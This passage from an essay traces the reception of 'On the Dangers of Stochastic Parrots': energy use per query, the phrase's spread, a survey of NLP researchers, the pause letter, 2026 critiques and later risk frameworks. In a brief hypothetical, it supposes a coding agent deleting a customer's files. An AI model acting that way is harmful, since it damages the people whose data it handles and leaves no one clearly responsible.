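The 2021 paper's discussion of energy use focused mostly on training, but hundreds of millions of people now use the models every day. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. In June of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, about as much as a 1,000-watt microwave oven uses in just over a second.

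OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours per prompt, answering them would use 850 megawatt-hours a day. In about a day and a half, that would equal the 1,287 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3.

These figures come from the companies themselves, and typical text prompts are a poor guide to the energy used by heavier work. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimated that a long prompt to the most demanding models used around 30 watt-hours, more than 100 times Google's median. An agent that works on a task for hours may generate as much text as thousands of ordinary answers.

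The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres together used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected the total to more than double by 2030. On the figures above, ChatGPT's prompts would use about 0.3 terawatt-hours a year. People worried about the climate therefore have little reason to feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe, but they have good reason to care how companies power new data centres.

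Gebru still makes the environmental argument. *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) introduces an interview in which she describes the toll of data centres and argues that they aren't really necessary. The damage depends on total energy use and on where the harm falls, so low energy use per query doesn't refute her argument. A low global average doesn't help a town that shares its water or power grid with a data centre. Whether the centres are necessary depends on what people get from them, which energy figures don't measure.

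### How the phrase outgrew the paper

In an interview that Bender and colleagues published in 2025, Bender said the authors had felt they were "on thin ice" with the passage that gave the paper its name, because in late 2020 people mostly used language models as components of larger systems and not to write text.

In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender took this as an attempt to belittle people so that he could make bigger claims for his software. She replied that people, unlike models, always experience the form and meaning of language together. Altman's joke works because people also produce one word after another, but that doesn't settle whether people or models mean anything by their words.

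In January 2024 the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM". By 2025 the paper had more than 8,000 citations, and companies and products had been named after it. Bender's collection of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes a New Yorker sketch called "Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?"

Some people use "stochastic parrot" as an insult. Bender considers it a plain description when applied to a language model, which she thinks has no inner life, but dehumanising when applied to a person. The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* attributes much of the confusion to the paper's title, because its few memorable words became better known than the paper's argument. The title doesn't mention the argument about accountability, for instance.

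### A divided field

When the phrase "stochastic parrots" became popular, language researchers had no consensus on whether language models could understand language. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael and colleagues report a survey of 480 people, carried out that May and June. They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Of the researchers whose answers they analysed, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

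The question was about what is possible, so the result doesn't mean that half the field thought GPT-3 understood language. When the question was about a model that also learned from other sources, such as images and sensors, 67% agreed. About one respondent in six therefore seems to have objected to training on text alone, not to the idea of a machine that understands. Bender and Koller had allowed for the same distinction. The survey came before ChatGPT, and well before the experiments and proofs that now bear on the question.

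Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in California in March 2025. Bubeck had led a Microsoft team that described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's report on the debate was titled "The Great Chatbot Debate: Do They Really Understand?", according to *Media*, Bender's list of her press appearances. The title shows how far public argument had narrowed to whether chatbots understand, leaving out reliance and accountability.

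### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter opened by warning of AI with "human-competitive intelligence" and cited the parrots paper first in support.

Gebru objected that the paper warns about the harm of claiming that language models have such intelligence. In a joint statement on 31 March, the four authors welcomed the letter's proposals for watermarks and for tracing the origin of synthetic media, which resembled their own, but said that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these proposals. In their view, the harms came from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and taking data. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose how they build their systems and answer for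 the results.

The authors were right about the citation, because the paper doesn't support the claim that language models compete with human intelligence. It would have been a good source for the letter's question about whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda and untruth. But the authors' objection doesn't rule out further danger from more capable systems. A company can exploit workers today and also build something next year that it can't control, and a law could address both.

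### What the authors and their critics said in 2026

Two of the critique's authors returned to the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2026. *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (Mitchell, 2026), published in March, defends the reason for using the phrase, although its title sounds like a retraction. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they infer that a model that writes fluently is intelligent. Mitchell writes that "the framing was designed to name" this mistake in reasoning. Her version of the critique can hold even if some models do have intelligent abilities, because fluency alone would still be a bad reason to believe that they do.

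Bender has conceded less. IEEE Spectrum interviewed her for the paper's fifth anniversary, under the headline "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'" (30 June 2026). She has also published replies to misconceptions and challenges people individually. When Salvaggio wrote that critics of AI could discuss it "without denying what they do", she asked what he thought the systems could do that she and her co-authors had denied.

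Many people attribute claims to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that it doesn't make, such as that language models are useless. One answer to the critique is that a network such as Othello-GPT can build a model of what its training sequences describe.

Kelsey Piper, writing in The Argument, thinks the phrase "stochastic parrots" now misleads the public. She calls it "highbrow misinformation", the philosopher Joseph Heath's term for statements that are rarely technically false but give educated readers the wrong idea. To show what the phrase originally described, she typed "who was the president in 1880" into the GPT-2 base model, which continued the sentence with invented history instead of answering. Meanwhile, Claude was modifying a video game for her and fixing a crash after reading the error message in a screenshot.

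A reader objected that post-training only shifts the predictions of a base model that already contains nearly all the information. Piper's comparison does exaggerate the effect of post-training, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, as she partly acknowledges. A large modern base model would do better than GPT-2 even without post-training.

Her more serious worry is that the phrase reassures readers. If they believe chatbots only guess words, they can dismiss warnings that AI will take jobs or act against human interests. Kempt and Lavie share this concern. Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, argues more sharply that an agent that works is a greater danger than a tool that malfunctions. He grants that machines don't understand as people do but considers this a tautology that doesn't help democratic societies decide where to allow such systems. He proposes public tests in which communities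 judge how a system behaves.

Lakel's criticism applies more to the phrase than to the paper. Bender and colleagues offered a basis for decisions in their recommendations and put "dangers" in the title. But someone who knows only the phrase could easily miss the warning, because parrots are not frightening. None of these critics reports an experiment on how the phrase affects people. A simple one would be to describe the same system to two groups, call it a stochastic parrot for only one of them, and ask both how much oversight it needs.

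### Critics of AI who want a different argument

Some people who share the authors' distrust of the AI industry also find the phrase "stochastic parrot" inadequate. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) argue that critics who use the phrase to counter hype and critics who soften their criticism as models improve both focus too much on whether the models work. Ray and Guest would rather ask what kind of work the models do and who it harms, including the women whose jobs they expect AI to displace. They keep the phrase but want people to use it precisely, to identify what someone gives up by handing thinking over to a machine.

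Salvaggio has stopped using the "stochastic parrots" metaphor for agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions to complete a task. In *On Flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, he explains that he had tried to extend the metaphor to "stochastic flocks", in which several copies of a model direct and check one another. He gave up partly because many listeners stopped paying attention once they heard the word "parrots".

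Bender replied that the phrase's status as a loyalty test was "not unrelated to misogyny", and Salvaggio agreed that the hostility towards a metaphor from four women was no coincidence. Bender also asked him to consider the privilege that let him walk away from it. Misogyny may well explain some of the abuse, but pointing that out doesn't answer Piper's argument about post-training or Salvaggio's about agents.

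Salvaggio argues that serious criticism never depended on AI being useless. A group of coding agents might produce a working program and still make errors harder to trace, use more energy and leave nobody clearly responsible. This is probably the best way to apply the 2021 argument to agents. An agent can delete a customer's files without any reader believing a fluent sentence, but someone must still be held responsible for the damage.

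### Which risk documents cite the paper

Official concern about false or biased output doesn't prove that the paper influenced anyone. Citations are better evidence, but the pause letter shows that they are imperfect too.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister company, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* in December 2021. It cites the parrots paper repeatedly and lists 21 risks in six areas. The risks include discrimination, misinformation, environmental harm and the danger that people will treat a humanlike system as a person and rely on it too much. It also covers risks that the parrots paper discussed less, such as help with cyberattacks.

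Google cited the paper within 14 months of firing Mitchell. Bloomberg covered this in April 2022 under the headline "Google Paper Cites Research at Center of Its Staff Firestorm". That month the company introduced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, in a paper co-written by Dean. The PaLM paper cites Bender and colleagues, describes the training data in a datasheet and reports emissions of about 271 tonnes. Those practices match the parrots paper's recommendations, although datasheets are older than that paper. Google did not follow its advice to look beyond ever larger models, since PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

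The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024. The 12 risks it lists include confabulation, harmful bias, environmental impacts and "human-AI configuration", which covers overreliance and treating software as human. The profile does not cite the parrots paper, but it does cite Weidinger and colleagues and Strubell's study of energy use, so some of the paper's ideas may have reached NIST through DeepMind. They may also have come from elsewhere, since research on automation bias is decades older than the paper.

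Like the critique, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers unreliable output and automation bias, which it treats as a threat to human autonomy. It gives more space to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and it drops the 2025 edition's separate chapters on bias and the environment. The shared topics are not evidence that the critique influenced the report. The European and Californian laws on disclosing training data are not evidence of its influence either, since they also address the concerns of copyright holders and privacy regulators.

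The paper's influence is easier to trace in how researchers classify risks than in rules that companies must obey. NIST's profile suggests just over 200 actions, such as documenting where training data came from and testing for confabulation, but all are voluntary.
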